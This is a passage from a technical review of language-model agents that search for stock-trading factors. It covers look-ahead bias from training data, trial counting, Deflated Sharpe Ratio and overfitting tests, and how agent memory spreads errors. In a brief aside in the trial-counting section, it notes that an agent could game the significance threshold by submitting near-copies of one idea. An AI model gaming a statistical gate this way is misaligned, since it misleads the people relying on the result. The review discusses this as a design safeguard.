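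Gao and colleagues also note that c was no longer statistically significant in 2024. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because LAP was almost exactly zero for every stock that year and so barely varied. Before 2024, a high LAP may also have marked heavily reported events, whose headlines could be more informative anyway. Better evidence comes from the date-only question, whose prompt contained no headline. Its answers predicted returns by themselves, and only in the half of the sample with higher LAP.

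The effect varies with the task. When the model used earnings calls to predict companies' investment spending, a one-standard-deviation increase in LAP strengthened the forecast by about 12%, compared with 32% for headlines.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five complete trading agents running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their results in two half-years when the market rose by nearly the same amount, one in the middle of 2021 and the other in the second half of 2024. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

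Three further tests point towards memory as the cause:

- Li and colleagues altered the news, prices and indicators that the agents received for ten large stocks. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same.
- They asked three language models 2,000 questions about past prices and market events. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of events.
- They trained two small models on stock data that included the test period. Accuracy on that period rose from just over 50% to 72% and 77%, but accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

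The comparison between 2021 and 2024 is less decisive than it looks. Sharpe ratios over six months are very noisy, and the five agents used the same model in the same two markets, so they are not five independent tests. An agent may also ignore altered inputs because it follows a crude rule, such as always buying. Li and colleagues write that returns collapse to a "statistical zero" after the cutoff, but their results for July 2024 to June 2025 include several profitable agents. One gained 28% on Apple while the shares fell 3%.

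Hiding dates is a common way to keep a model from using future information, but it doesn't reliably work. *MemTrial* (2026) had language models divide a portfolio among asset classes and compared the results with an equal split. On a measure of investor utility, GPT-4.1-mini with dates hidden beat the equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month before its training cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points afterwards. Showing the dates did not increase the advantage before the cutoff, presumably because the model can recognise a period from the data alone. Telling a model to ignore later events is also unreliable, and *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites evidence that it suppresses only some of what the model knows.

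### How serious this is for factor discovery

Pan and colleagues consider the risk mild for agents that search for factors, describing the leakage as "soft, not absent". Their agent uses GPT-5.2 throughout, but the model works from descriptions of company characteristics. Its formula also has to score every stock by the same rule, so memorized details about one stock, such as what Kodak did in July 2020, are of little use.

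This argument is persuasive for memories of single events, but less so for general knowledge. Pan and colleagues test factors on data from 2020 to 2025, and GPT-5.2's training data could cover most of that period. If that training data shows that profitable companies did well in those years, the model may propose more factors based on profitability, and those factors will seem to work in the test. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider it worse when they rerun the agent at a series of past dates, because the same model has hindsight at every date. Human researchers also have hindsight, but few have read as much text as a language model is trained on.

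None of these studies measured the effect for factor formulas. The closest evidence comes from comparisons with models trained only on text from before each test date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two such series, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with a new version for each year from 1999 to 2024. They used each model to turn news headlines into numbers, fitted a regression on past returns, and traded on its predictions from 2008 to 2023. ChronoBERT reached a Sharpe ratio of 4.80, close to the 4.90 of the much larger Llama 3.1, which was trained on text through 2023. The researchers conclude that look-ahead bias is modest in this task.

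That comparison mixes the effect of later text with differences in size and design. ChronoGPT, whose design is closer to Llama's, reached only 4.48. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of the same model, which better isolates the effect of later text. Using the latest version for all years raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 in one model family, from 3.37 to 3.52 in a second, and from 0.86 to 1.46 in a fine-tuned version of the second.

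Pan and colleagues are probably right about agents that only combine numerical characteristics, but their argument does not extend to an agent that reads company news or can name individual stocks, industries or dates in its rules. Writing code does not remove the problem either. When Li and colleagues had the model write code to trade Apple stock instead of choosing the trades itself, 62% of the decisions stayed the same after they altered the inputs, compared with 66% to 92% for the other systems.

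Before a search, an operator can check for general knowledge by asking the model, without giving it data, which families of factors did best in the planned test window. This adapts a question that Gao and colleagues asked. If the model's ranking is accurate, the window is not a blind test.

### What the controls cost

| Control | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point-in-time data | Later revisions, wrong dates and missing companies | Commercial data and careful maintenance |
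| Features that cannot express look-ahead | Formulas that read later data | Ideas outside the approved list |
| Tests after the training cutoff | The model's memory of the test period | Very short samples |
| Models trained only on earlier text | The same, over a longer history | Weaker models and repeated training |
| Live logged forecasts | Both routes | Years of waiting and no second attempt |

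The first two controls don't address the model's memory. Restricting the features takes little work once the list exists, but the list tends to stay narrow. Gencay left news and company accounts out of the main searches because these outside sources made the results hard to reproduce.

Testing after the training cutoff is the simplest protection against memory, and the shortage of data is its great weakness. Gencay gives a useful approximation:

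t-statistic ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

We can use this to calculate how good a strategy must be before a clean sample is likely to give a statistically significant result. The table uses the usual threshold of t = 2.

| Clean data | Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 |
| 25 months | 1.4 |
| 4 years | 1.0 |
| 11 years | 0.6 |

A strategy with the Sharpe ratio shown has only about a 50% chance of reaching the threshold. The figures also apply only to a single rule chosen in advance, because the best of many rules must meet a higher threshold.

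Pan and colleagues considered using GPT-4o-mini, whose October 2023 cutoff would have left about 25 months of later data for testing. They decided this was too short, and the older model would also have been a weaker researcher. A newer model, however, may have been trained on information about some of those months. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* also reports that some models have information about events after their published cutoffs. An operator should leave a margin of several months after the cutoff and record which model proposed each factor.

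Models trained on dated text allow longer test samples but have been too small to do the agent's job. ChronoBERT has 149 million parameters, reads at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and is designed to analyse text rather than write it. Its developers, He and colleagues, had only 7 billion tokens of suitable text from before 2000, so they trained the first version on it more than 70 times over. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, with yearly versions from 2013 to 2024. Portfolios based on them performed nearly as well as those based on models trained on later text. According to *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), the company PiT-Inference sells a version with more than 500 billion parameters. A model of that size might be able to run a research agent, but the buyer has to rely on the company's account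 of its training data.

Dates on training text can also be wrong, as *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges. The paper checks for this by asking each model to name the winners of presidential elections held after its training cutoff. None named a future first-term president. This is reassuring, but the test covers only a few very famous events. Asking about thousands of individual stocks and dates would be a harder test.

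Other methods try to correct an ordinary model. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) uses a second prompt to bring out what the model has memorized, then subtracts its effect from the probabilities of each possible answer. This needs no retraining, but it requires access to those probabilities and an estimate of how much to subtract for each company and date. *TEMPO* (2026) instead trains the model to avoid later information, and rewards accurate answers only once all the sampled answers are free of it. Both methods take less compute than training a new model for every year, but an operator still has to show that no memory of later information remains.

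Live forecasts avoid these difficulties. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026), a language model has searched the web and scored every stock in the Russell 1000 index each trading day since April 2025. Chen and Pu collect the scores after the market closes and simulate buying at the next opening. Over nine months, the 20 highest-ranked stocks gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index, and had a Sharpe ratio of 2.43. After adjustment for common risk factors, the excess return was 0.18% a day, with a t-statistic of 2.46.

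The method rules out look-ahead, but nine months is a short test, and the typical error in the Sharpe ratio is about 1.2. The advantage faded quickly when Chen and Pu included more than the top stocks. They also used the latest available version of the model, so the results may not reflect any single version. Nobody can repeat the experiment, because the web as it stood on those days no longer exists.

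A factor is easier to test live than a model that reads the news. Once the factor's formula is fixed, it can run without the language model, so later model upgrades don't affect the test. Zhang's software for such tests stores a hash of the hypothesis and of the code that will evaluate it, will not run until the required data exist, and allows only one verdict. The test needs negligible computing, but a factor with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would need about four years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

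## Counting every trial and correcting for luck

A strategy can do well by luck even in a test free of look-ahead, and an agent can run many tests quickly and report only the best result. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, a follow-up to his earlier study, Gencay (2026) ran searches of a hundred strategies, and each search took 28 to 80 minutes. A search cost about $1.80 in model fees with GPT-4.1 and $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5.

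### Why the best of many worthless strategies looks good

Suppose an agent tests 100 strategies on five years of data, and none of them has any skill. Each measured Sharpe ratio will typically miss the true value of zero by about 1/√5, or 0.45. Some errors are positive and some negative, and the strategy that comes first is the one with the largest positive error. Its expected Sharpe ratio is approximately

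expected best = s × K(N)

K(N) = (1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here N is the number of trials and s is the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios. The function z(p) gives the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. K(N) is how many standard deviations the largest of N random draws is above their average.

For 100 trials, z(0.99) is 2.33 and z(0.9963) is 2.68, so K is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. Multiplying by 0.45 gives a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1. The table shows the same calculation for other searches, assuming the trials are independent.

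| Trials | K(N) | Best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

An operator can also run the calculation backwards to find how long a backtest must be before a given Sharpe ratio is surprising. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) calls this the minimum backtest length. To keep the expected best Sharpe ratio among 100 worthless strategies below 1, the backtest needs at least 6.4 years of data, or about 15 years for 10,000 strategies.

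The threshold rises by only about half between 100 trials and 10,000, so a small error in the count does little harm. Having no count is much worse, because a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years could then be strong evidence or just what chance would produce. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues complained in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) that analysts and academics rarely report how many configurations they tried.

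### The Deflated Sharpe Ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this reasoning into a test. It has four steps:

1. Count the trials and compute the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios.
2. Compute the threshold, SR₀ = s × K(N).
3. Subtract the threshold from the winner's Sharpe ratio and divide by the standard error of that ratio.
4. Convert the result into a probability with the normal distribution.

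In one line, with Φ for the normal distribution function and T for the number of returns,

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) ]

The Sharpe ratios in this formula are per period, such as per day, not annualised. The square root in the denominator corrects for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. For example, a strategy that sells insurance makes many small gains and a few large losses, so its returns have negative skewness. This increases the standard error and makes the test harder to pass.

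In Gencay's main search, for example, GPT-4.1 composed 100 strategies for US stocks using a rotating list of 20 hints, such as momentum or low volatility. The ledger ended with 102 trials. The best strategy was a contrarian one that combined a price indicator with unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio over the design period, 2017 to 2021, was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts.

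The threshold for this search was 1.21, which is 0.48 below the strategy's Sharpe ratio. Without the correction for skewness and kurtosis, the standard error over five years is about 0.45, so the strategy was 1.07 standard errors above the threshold. That corresponds to a Deflated Sharpe Ratio of 0.86, below the 0.95 that Gencay requires. The strategy would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.95 to pass. If someone had chosen it in advance and tested nothing else, it would have been 3.8 standard errors above zero and would have passed.

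In the held-out years, 2022 to 2025, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and gained 4.7% in total, while holding all the stocks gained 40.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio runs from -0.80 to 1.14, so these four years do not prove that the strategy is worthless, but they do not support the figure of 1.69.

The score depends on the search that produced a strategy as well as on the strategy itself. When Gencay deflated the score of an equally weighted portfolio of all stocks as if it had been chosen as the best of the same 102 trials, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.45, although the portfolio's returns had not changed.

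A high score doesn't rule out look-ahead, as the planted oracle showed, or distinguish skill from a rising market. Simply owning stocks passes the test, and so would a complicated rule that amounts to owning stocks. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) points out that the standard error ignores correlation between one period's return and the next. If a strategy's returns look smooth because the underlying prices are stale, the test counts more independent observations than there are.

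The threshold also depends on s. An agent that fills the ledger with mediocre copies of one idea makes the Sharpe ratios more alike, which reduces s and can lower the threshold. Gencay's follow-up therefore sets a minimum for s before the search, and in one version never lets the threshold fall.

Some investors may prefer a correction in familiar units. Harvey (2013), in work with Liu, proposed reducing a reported Sharpe ratio by a "haircut" that depends on the number of tests. This method also requires an accurate count of every test run.

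### The probability of backtest overfitting

A second test examines the selection process instead of the winner. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate how often choosing the best backtest leads to a below-average choice. The calculation uses the returns of every candidate, including the failures:

1. Cut the design period into equal blocks. Gencay uses 16.
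2. Take eight of the blocks as the search data and the other eight as the test data. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each split, find the candidate with the best Sharpe ratio on the search data.
4. Record where that candidate ranks among all candidates on the test data.
5. Compute the share of splits in which it ranks at or below the median. This share is the probability of backtest overfitting, or PBO.

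If past performance did not predict rank, the PBO would be about 0.5. A value near 0 means winners tend to stay near the top, and a value near 1 means they tend to fall into the bottom half.

The PBO was a useful warning when Gencay's agent searched 39 exchange-traded funds. It was 0.80 on design data alone, and the Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy then fell from 0.37 in the design period to -0.23 in the held-out years.

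But in the 102-trial search the PBO was only 0.01, even though the winner's performance collapsed. Most of the other candidates were losing money, so the winner could keep its high rank while earning almost nothing. A low PBO shows that the search picked one of its better candidates, but it is not evidence of profit.

The number of splits can also make the result look more precise than it is. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the method for neglecting the high correlation between its test sets, which reuse the same blocks. With about 20 candidates, the ranks are also coarse. An operator who keeps only the winning strategies cannot calculate the PBO.

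### What Gencay's other searches found

With Claude Sonnet 5 in place of GPT-4.1, the agent searched more widely. Its 80 valid proposals used 39 different combinations of features, compared with 22 for GPT-4.1. The best proposal had a design Sharpe ratio of 0.44 and lost 29% in the held-out years. Its Deflated Sharpe Ratio was 0.18.

Gencay also ran a smaller search five times with GPT-4.1, with 18 trials in each run. The winning strategies in all five runs came from the same family, which trades on breakouts in volatility. All five made money in the held-out years, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but none passed, because their Deflated Sharpe Ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29.

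The five runs used one model and one dataset, and three of them produced nearly identical strategies, so their matching results don't count as five separate confirmations. They show that the model returns to the same idea. The strategies also hardly improved on holding all the stocks equally, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same years.

Gencay checked whether his test could accept any strategy, because a test that rejects everything would be useless. He used the 39 funds and a longer held-out period, 2017 to 2025, and certified a strategy if the 95% confidence interval for its held-out Sharpe ratio excluded zero. Two passive benchmarks passed. SPY, the S&P 500 fund, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 (interval 0.24 to 1.53), and an equal-weighted portfolio of all 39 funds had a ratio of 0.71 (interval 0.07 to 1.46).

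This is a fairly weak check. It shows that the procedure can detect nine good years for owning assets, but nobody knows how often it would detect a real trading edge of moderate size.

The follow-up moved the correction into the search loop. The system updated the threshold after each trial and reported "no certifiable discovery" if its best candidate fell short at the end. With this gate, 36 of 37 searches reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. The confidence interval for the held-out Sharpe ratio contained zero in all 53 searches, including the one that passed the gate.

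The gate stopped the system from presenting lucky results as discoveries, though it did not make the agent a better researcher. The gate could also save money. When Gencay let the search stop once the threshold had stayed at or above the best result for three trials in a row, it ended after 8 or 9 trials and cost about $0.10.

It is unknown how many real discoveries this approach misses. A search that stops at the ninth idea will not find a good fiftieth one, and Gencay never inserted a real edge to check whether the gate would accept it. Repeatedly checking a result until it passes also weakens an ordinary test. Tests that remain valid under continuous monitoring are a separate tool.

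### What counts as a trial

All these corrections depend on N, and people can disagree about which candidates to include in it. A useful rule is to count every candidate whose performance on the data a person or machine has checked.

| Event | Trials to count |
|---|---|
| The system rejects a proposal before running it | None, but record the proposal |
| The agent tests an idea and abandons it | One |
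| The agent tests a near-copy of an earlier idea | One |
| The agent runs a model with five random seeds and keeps the best | Five |
| The operator averages five seeds, as planned in advance | One |
| Another agent has searched the same data | All of its trials |

**Near-copies.** These are very common. In Gencay's follow-up, 61% to 69% of the candidates in a typical full-length GPT-4.1 search had returns with a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of an earlier candidate. With Claude Sonnet 5 the figure was about 43%. One analysis of the correlations suggested that a hundred trials amounted to only six to eight independent ones. A second measure,

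effective trials = N / (1 + (N − 1) × average correlation)

gave 10 to 32. Even a small average correlation makes a large difference, since 100 trials with an average correlation of 0.1 count as about nine.

*Equity Strategy Backtesting* uses the effective number of trials in the Deflated Sharpe Ratio. This is statistically reasonable, because 100 copies of a strategy do not provide 100 separate chances of a lucky result. Using the effective number in Gencay's searches would have lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36. He still uses the full count, because an agent could reduce the effective number by submitting more copies. The full count is safer for a gate that an agent faces repeatedly, and an operator can report the effective number beside it.

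Zhang avoids much of this problem by rejecting near-copies before they run and admitting at most two candidates from any family of ideas. At most three candidates reach validation, where he divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number on the shortlist. With three candidates, each has to pass at the 1.7% level.

**Seeds and settings.** A random seed fixes the chance elements in training a model, and choosing the best of several seeds is also a search. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) counts 2,916 combinations of settings with five seeds each, or 14,580 trials, though this is the size of the grid, not the number of completed runs. None of the study's performance margins survive the correction. Including the seeds raises K(N) by only about 11%, so there is little reason to leave them out.

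Sometimes nobody knows how many variants a researcher tried. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies trading signals from language models, documents at least eight but has no record of the true number. It therefore also reports the Deflated Sharpe Ratio for several larger values of N, the assumed number of variants tried. An investor who buys a signal from someone else can do the same to find how large N would have to be before the result stopped passing.

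**Earlier and parallel searches.** Trials from earlier campaigns still count when a new campaign uses the same data. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) keeps one ledger for the whole project. The ledger held 545 trials when the strategies specified in advance were evaluated, and 1,620 after a later exploratory study. Most of these trials measured something other than a Sharpe ratio, so the paper takes s from a theoretical formula instead of from the ledger. With only 139 test days, the threshold for one strategy was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 a year, and no strategy in the paper came near it.

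Gencay's five repeated runs raise the same issue on a smaller scale. He corrected each winner for the 18 trials in its own run. Someone who picked the best of all five winners would need to correct for 90 trials, which raises K(N) by about a third. An agent that starts with a memory of accepted factors also inherits the trials used to find them, and it may treat an earlier false finding as a precedent.

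For each dataset, a firm can keep one count of the searches run by all its agents and teams, although it cannot count the searches its competitors run on the same prices.

### Does an economic rationale prevent data mining?

Huang and Fan argue that their agent "systematically resists p-hacking", the practice of trying analyses until one looks significant. Their argument rests mainly on two safeguards. The agent must give an economic reason with each formula, and Huang and Fan test the accepted factors on later years not used to select them.

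They compare the required reason to a Bayesian prior, a belief held before seeing the data. If the agent proposes only formulas that make economic sense, it tests fewer of them and a larger share should be real. Suppose a gate passes 5% of worthless factors and half of the real ones. If 1% of the candidates are real, about 9% of those that pass are real. If 10% of the candidates are real, that share rises to about 53%.

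Nobody has measured whether the requirement has this effect. A language model can easily write a plausible reason for almost any formula, and a reason that would also fit the opposite result rules out little. Huang and Fan describe lagged flow pressure as using the previous day's surprise in trading to test whether price pressure "reverses or persists". The factor lost a little money in the test years, but the description would have fit a gain equally well.

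All twelve accepted factors came with reasons, but five had no statistically significant return in the test years after adjustment for standard risk factors. The reasons for those five, such as gradual information diffusion and investor attention, are no less convincing than the reasons for the other seven. Gencay's agent also worked from economic hypotheses and produced readable strategies, but none of the strategies passed.

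Huang and Fan compare their agent's factors with those from a more traditional AI method. In a simple linear combination, the agent's factors returned 58.8% a year and the others 30.9%. This supports the system as a whole, but it is little evidence about the effect of requiring a rationale, because the two methods may differ in many other ways. A direct test would be to run the same agent with and without the requirement, using the same number of trials.

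The statistical part of the defence is stronger but incomplete. Huang and Fan require a t-statistic above 3.0 to allow for "thousands of implicit regressions", and they call their set of gates a "functional heuristic" for the Deflated Sharpe Ratio. But their threshold stays the same however many candidates the agent tries. A worthless factor exceeds 3.0 by luck about once in 740 tests, so about four of 3,000 independent worthless candidates would exceed it. The minimum Sharpe ratio would remove some of these, but it measures much the same performance on the same data.

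A test on later years is valuable because the agent cannot tune its formulas to data it never receives, but it is still only one noisy test. In Gencay's study of funds, a portfolio with random weights gained 23% over nine held-out years. The test also becomes less reliable each time researchers look at the test years and then revise the system, as Huang and Fan's two published versions illustrate.

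Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the performance of their combined portfolio. A Sharpe ratio of 2.75 over four years corresponds to a t-statistic of about 5.5, well above the 3.9 expected from the best of 10,000 worthless strategies. The more serious doubts are about trading costs, the inconsistent figures and the lack of an independent replication, which correcting for the number of trials cannot resolve.

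A rationale does help if it leads someone to write down a single prediction, including its direction, and test only that. With one trial there is no selection to correct for, so the threshold falls to zero. The prediction can still be wrong. Gencay entered his own gold-trading system this way. It had gained 34% from 2007 to 2016, but lost 13% over the next nine years while gold gained 257%.

### How much data a real edge needs

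The test used to rule out lucky strategies also makes good ones hard to confirm, because the t-statistic grows only with the square root of the number of years. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years for an even chance of reaching t = 2, and about 22 years for an 80% chance.

A strategy chosen by searching through many trials needs much more data. The table shows how many years of data a strategy needs for an even chance of reaching a Deflated Sharpe Ratio of 0.95. It assumes that returns are normally distributed and that trials are independent, with Sharpe ratios that vary only by chance.

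| True Sharpe ratio | Chosen in advance | 100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.5 years | 48 years | 84 years |
| 1.0 | 2.7 years | 17 years | 30 years |
| 2.0 | 0.7 years | 4.4 years | 7.6 years |

The times in the first column are shorter than the eleven years above because a score of 0.95 corresponds to t = 1.64, a lower standard than t = 2.

Few datasets cover 48 years and few patterns last that long, so a large search on daily stock data can confirm only exceptional strategies. An operator who expects moderate strategies should test fewer ideas, or look for strategies that make many independent bets. Gencay notes that a firm making thousands of trades a day can gather enough evidence in months.

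This is also the best reason not to take his results as proof that agents find nothing. As he puts it, "Non-certification is not non-existence". One of the strategies he failed to certify was time-series momentum, which buys assets that have been rising and is among the best-documented patterns in finance. It gained 55% over nine held-out years, but its Sharpe ratio of 0.49 gives a t-statistic of only about 1.5. In the follow-up, the typical confidence interval was the measured Sharpe ratio plus or minus about 0.9, so even a fairly profitable strategy could have failed certification. Zhang makes a similar point about his own rejections, some of which rest on 46 days of prediction-market data or 60 weekends of fund flows.

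The reply has limits because it applies equally to every worthless strategy that fails. An operator can, however, record how much evidence is missing. The five volatility-breakout strategies had held-out Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70 over four years, equivalent to t-statistics of about 1.2 to 1.4. If those ratios held, the strategies would reach t = 2 after another four to eight years.

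## Controlling what the agent's memory carries forward

When a worthless factor passes its gate by luck, the system usually stores it as a success, and the agent reads that record before proposing the next factor. One false result can therefore steer the search for many iterations. But an agent without a memory would keep proposing the same few ideas, so operators have to control the memory instead of removing it.

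### What a research memory holds

The simplest design is a log. *From Hypotheses to Factors* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches for factors in cryptocurrencies. Before each round, the agent reads a log of every earlier candidate, with its scores and a written interpretation. The system adds to the log but never changes earlier entries. The next candidates are a mix of new hypotheses and mechanical variants of factors that passed, such as the same score delayed by a day or averaged over several days.

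Over five rounds, the search narrowed from size, volatility, price range, liquidity and momentum to the single idea that small, thinly traded tokens with wide daily price ranges and rising prices tend to outperform. The agent may have narrowed its search because the evidence supported this idea, or because each round started from the last round's winners. In later data not used in the search, a portfolio of the accepted factors had a Sharpe ratio of 1.55 after costs, which favours the first explanation. But a version that weighted tokens by market value performed poorly, so the profit came from tokens too small to absorb much money.

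SEADS, the agent by Pan and colleagues, has three tiers of memory. The first holds basic statistics on each company characteristic, the second records the outcome of every candidate factor, and the third holds a limited set of written lessons. Accepted factors go into a separate library. In one call, the language model reads the memory and plans the round, by default giving 70% of the places to new families of signals and the rest to variations on earlier successes. It then writes the factors in separate calls, each of which includes only the earlier attempts that share at least one variable with its assignment.

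*X-ALPHA* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the memory to choose the theme of the next research cycle. The system writes a GOOD record for each factor in its top class and a BAD record, explaining the failed assumption, for each factor that fails the basic gate. A planner reads these records and looks for an open question. For example, after several cycles on how trading recovers from a surge in volume, it turned to whether the shape of that recovery predicts delayed price moves.

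Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaMemo*, store edits instead of formulas. Their agent improves factors by changing them, for instance by lengthening a time window or adding a condition, and the memory records which kinds of change have worked. A good new factor doesn't prove that the change was useful, because the original may have been good already. The memory therefore computes

credit = quality of the new factor − average quality of earlier factors made from similarly good originals

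Quality here is the average IC divided by its standard deviation, ignoring the sign. Suppose an edit raises a factor's quality from 0.30 to 0.32, but edits to similar factors have on average produced 0.33. The edit gets a credit of -0.01, even though it improved the factor. The system also checks which change the language model actually made, since this can differ from the one requested.

### How one mistake becomes many

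Guo and colleagues designed AQuA's sealed sandbox around a particular fear about memory, which goes as follows:

1. The agent writes a factor with a small look-ahead error, and the reviewer misses it.
2. The error raises the score, so the factor passes.
3. The system stores the factor as a successful precedent.
4. The agent proposes variations on it. They inherit the error and also score well.
5. The memory now holds several results that agree, so the idea looks better supported than it did at first.

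As they put it, such a loop can "amplify an undetected error as readily as a genuine discovery".

Luck can start the same process without any error in the code. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 ideas, of which 5% are real. The gate passes 80% of the real ideas (its statistical power) and 5% of the worthless ones. Of the 50 real ideas, 40 pass. Of the 950 worthless ideas, about 47 pass. The memory then holds about 87 successes, and 54% of them are false. In general,

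false share = (1 − p) × a / (p × w + (1 − p) × a)

where p is the share of ideas that are real, w is the power and a is the chance that a worthless idea passes.

| Real ideas | Power | Worthless ideas that pass | False share of stored successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 54% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| 5% | 30% | 5% | 76% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 86% |

The third row is probably closest to a search for moderate strategies in daily stock data, where a few years of returns give little statistical power.

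The stored failures are much more reliable. In the first example, about 912 ideas fail and 10 of them are real, so a recorded failure is wrong about 1% of the time. Those 10 are still a fifth of all the real ideas, and an agent that never returns to a failed idea loses them.

Compounding begins when the agent chooses which successes to imitate. Suppose two of the 87 successes, about 2%, contain a leak of future information. Leaks tend to score highest. If both are among the ten best scores and the agent bases its next 100 proposals equally on those ten, 20 proposals will copy a leak, and nearly all of those will pass. At least about a fifth of the new successes will then contain a leak.

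### Evidence that agents repeat their own errors

The direct evidence comes from agents outside finance. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that retrieve similar past tasks and use them as examples. One answers questions about medical records by writing code, one plans a car's path, and one identifies network attacks. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, even when the stored output was wrong.

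They compared four rules for adding to the memory. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| Rule | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to a small set of initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add every result | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add results that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add only results that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

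Agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of them. To check that stored errors were the cause, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but with the outputs in those examples corrected, and its performance improved immediately. Without the correction, the agent fell further behind as it worked, whether it stored everything or a language model chose what to store.

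A factor agent can't use the best rule for deciding what to keep in memory, because that rule requires correct answers to check against, and nobody has those for future returns. A backtest gate is more like relying on the language model's approval, which helped one agent a great deal but left another worse off than with a fixed memory.

Written lessons can carry errors further than examples do. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a faulty lesson shapes what the agent does, the system records those actions, and the agent later draws the same faulty lesson from the record. Deleting the original lesson leaves the record in place, so the error can come back.

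Their alternative is to keep the factual records, write guidance for each task from them, and discard the guidance afterwards. They tested this on text-based household tasks and simulated online shopping. On the household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 55% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 27% when it stored it for reuse. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 96% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 93% when it stored it. Discarding the guidance also gave better results in both shopping comparisons, by 12 and 7 percentage points.

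These tasks give quick and fairly clear feedback. Lessons drawn from noisy backtests probably contain more errors, which strengthens the case for discarding them, but the records behind them are also less reliable. The evidence for the cycle is weaker than the evidence on performance, because Wang and colleagues found only statistical associations between faulty lessons and later ones.

### When validation results reach the memory

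A validation window can check a shortlist only if the search that produced the shortlist did not use that window. Memory can carry validation results into the search even if the agent never reads the validation data. In X-Alpha, a factor enters the top class partly because of its performance in the validation year, 2021, and the system then writes the factor's hypothesis to memory. The next cycle starts from ideas that worked in 2021, so from the second cycle on, 2021 is in effect part of the search data, and new factors are likely to do well in that year whether or not they work in any other.

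Systems differ a great deal in what they let through.

| System | Results that can reach the memory | Data that stay unused |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaMemo | 2016–2020 | 2022–2025 |
| Crypto agent of Huang and colleagues | 2020–2022, and possibly 2023 | 2024 onwards |
| X-Alpha | 2011–2020, and 2021 through the choice of top factors | 2022–2025 |
| AQuA, model system | Scores on the validation data | 2021–2025 |
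| AQuA, factor system | Scores on the validation data | No separate test reported |

In the crypto agent, only data from the training years determines which factors pass, but the system may also record validation statistics "for diagnosis". The agent reads the log before every round, so any validation statistics in it can influence the next proposals. An operator can prevent this by keeping those statistics in a separate file that the agent cannot read.

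Guo and colleagues report a very high IC of about 0.19 for AQuA's factor system on cryptocurrencies. This figure comes from the same validation data that guided the search, so it measures how well the search fitted those data.

A library of accepted factors can also leak holdout results. If factors must pass the holdout to enter the library, an agent that reads the library learns which ideas worked in the holdout. The same happens when a person reads the holdout result and adds a note to the agent's memory. The safe rule is that no holdout result, including a rejection, returns to the campaign that produced the candidate. This rule can waste much of the agent's remaining budget on variants of a factor that people already know has failed. An operator who wants to tell the agent the result should close the campaign and treat that holdout as used.

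### Learning or fitting?

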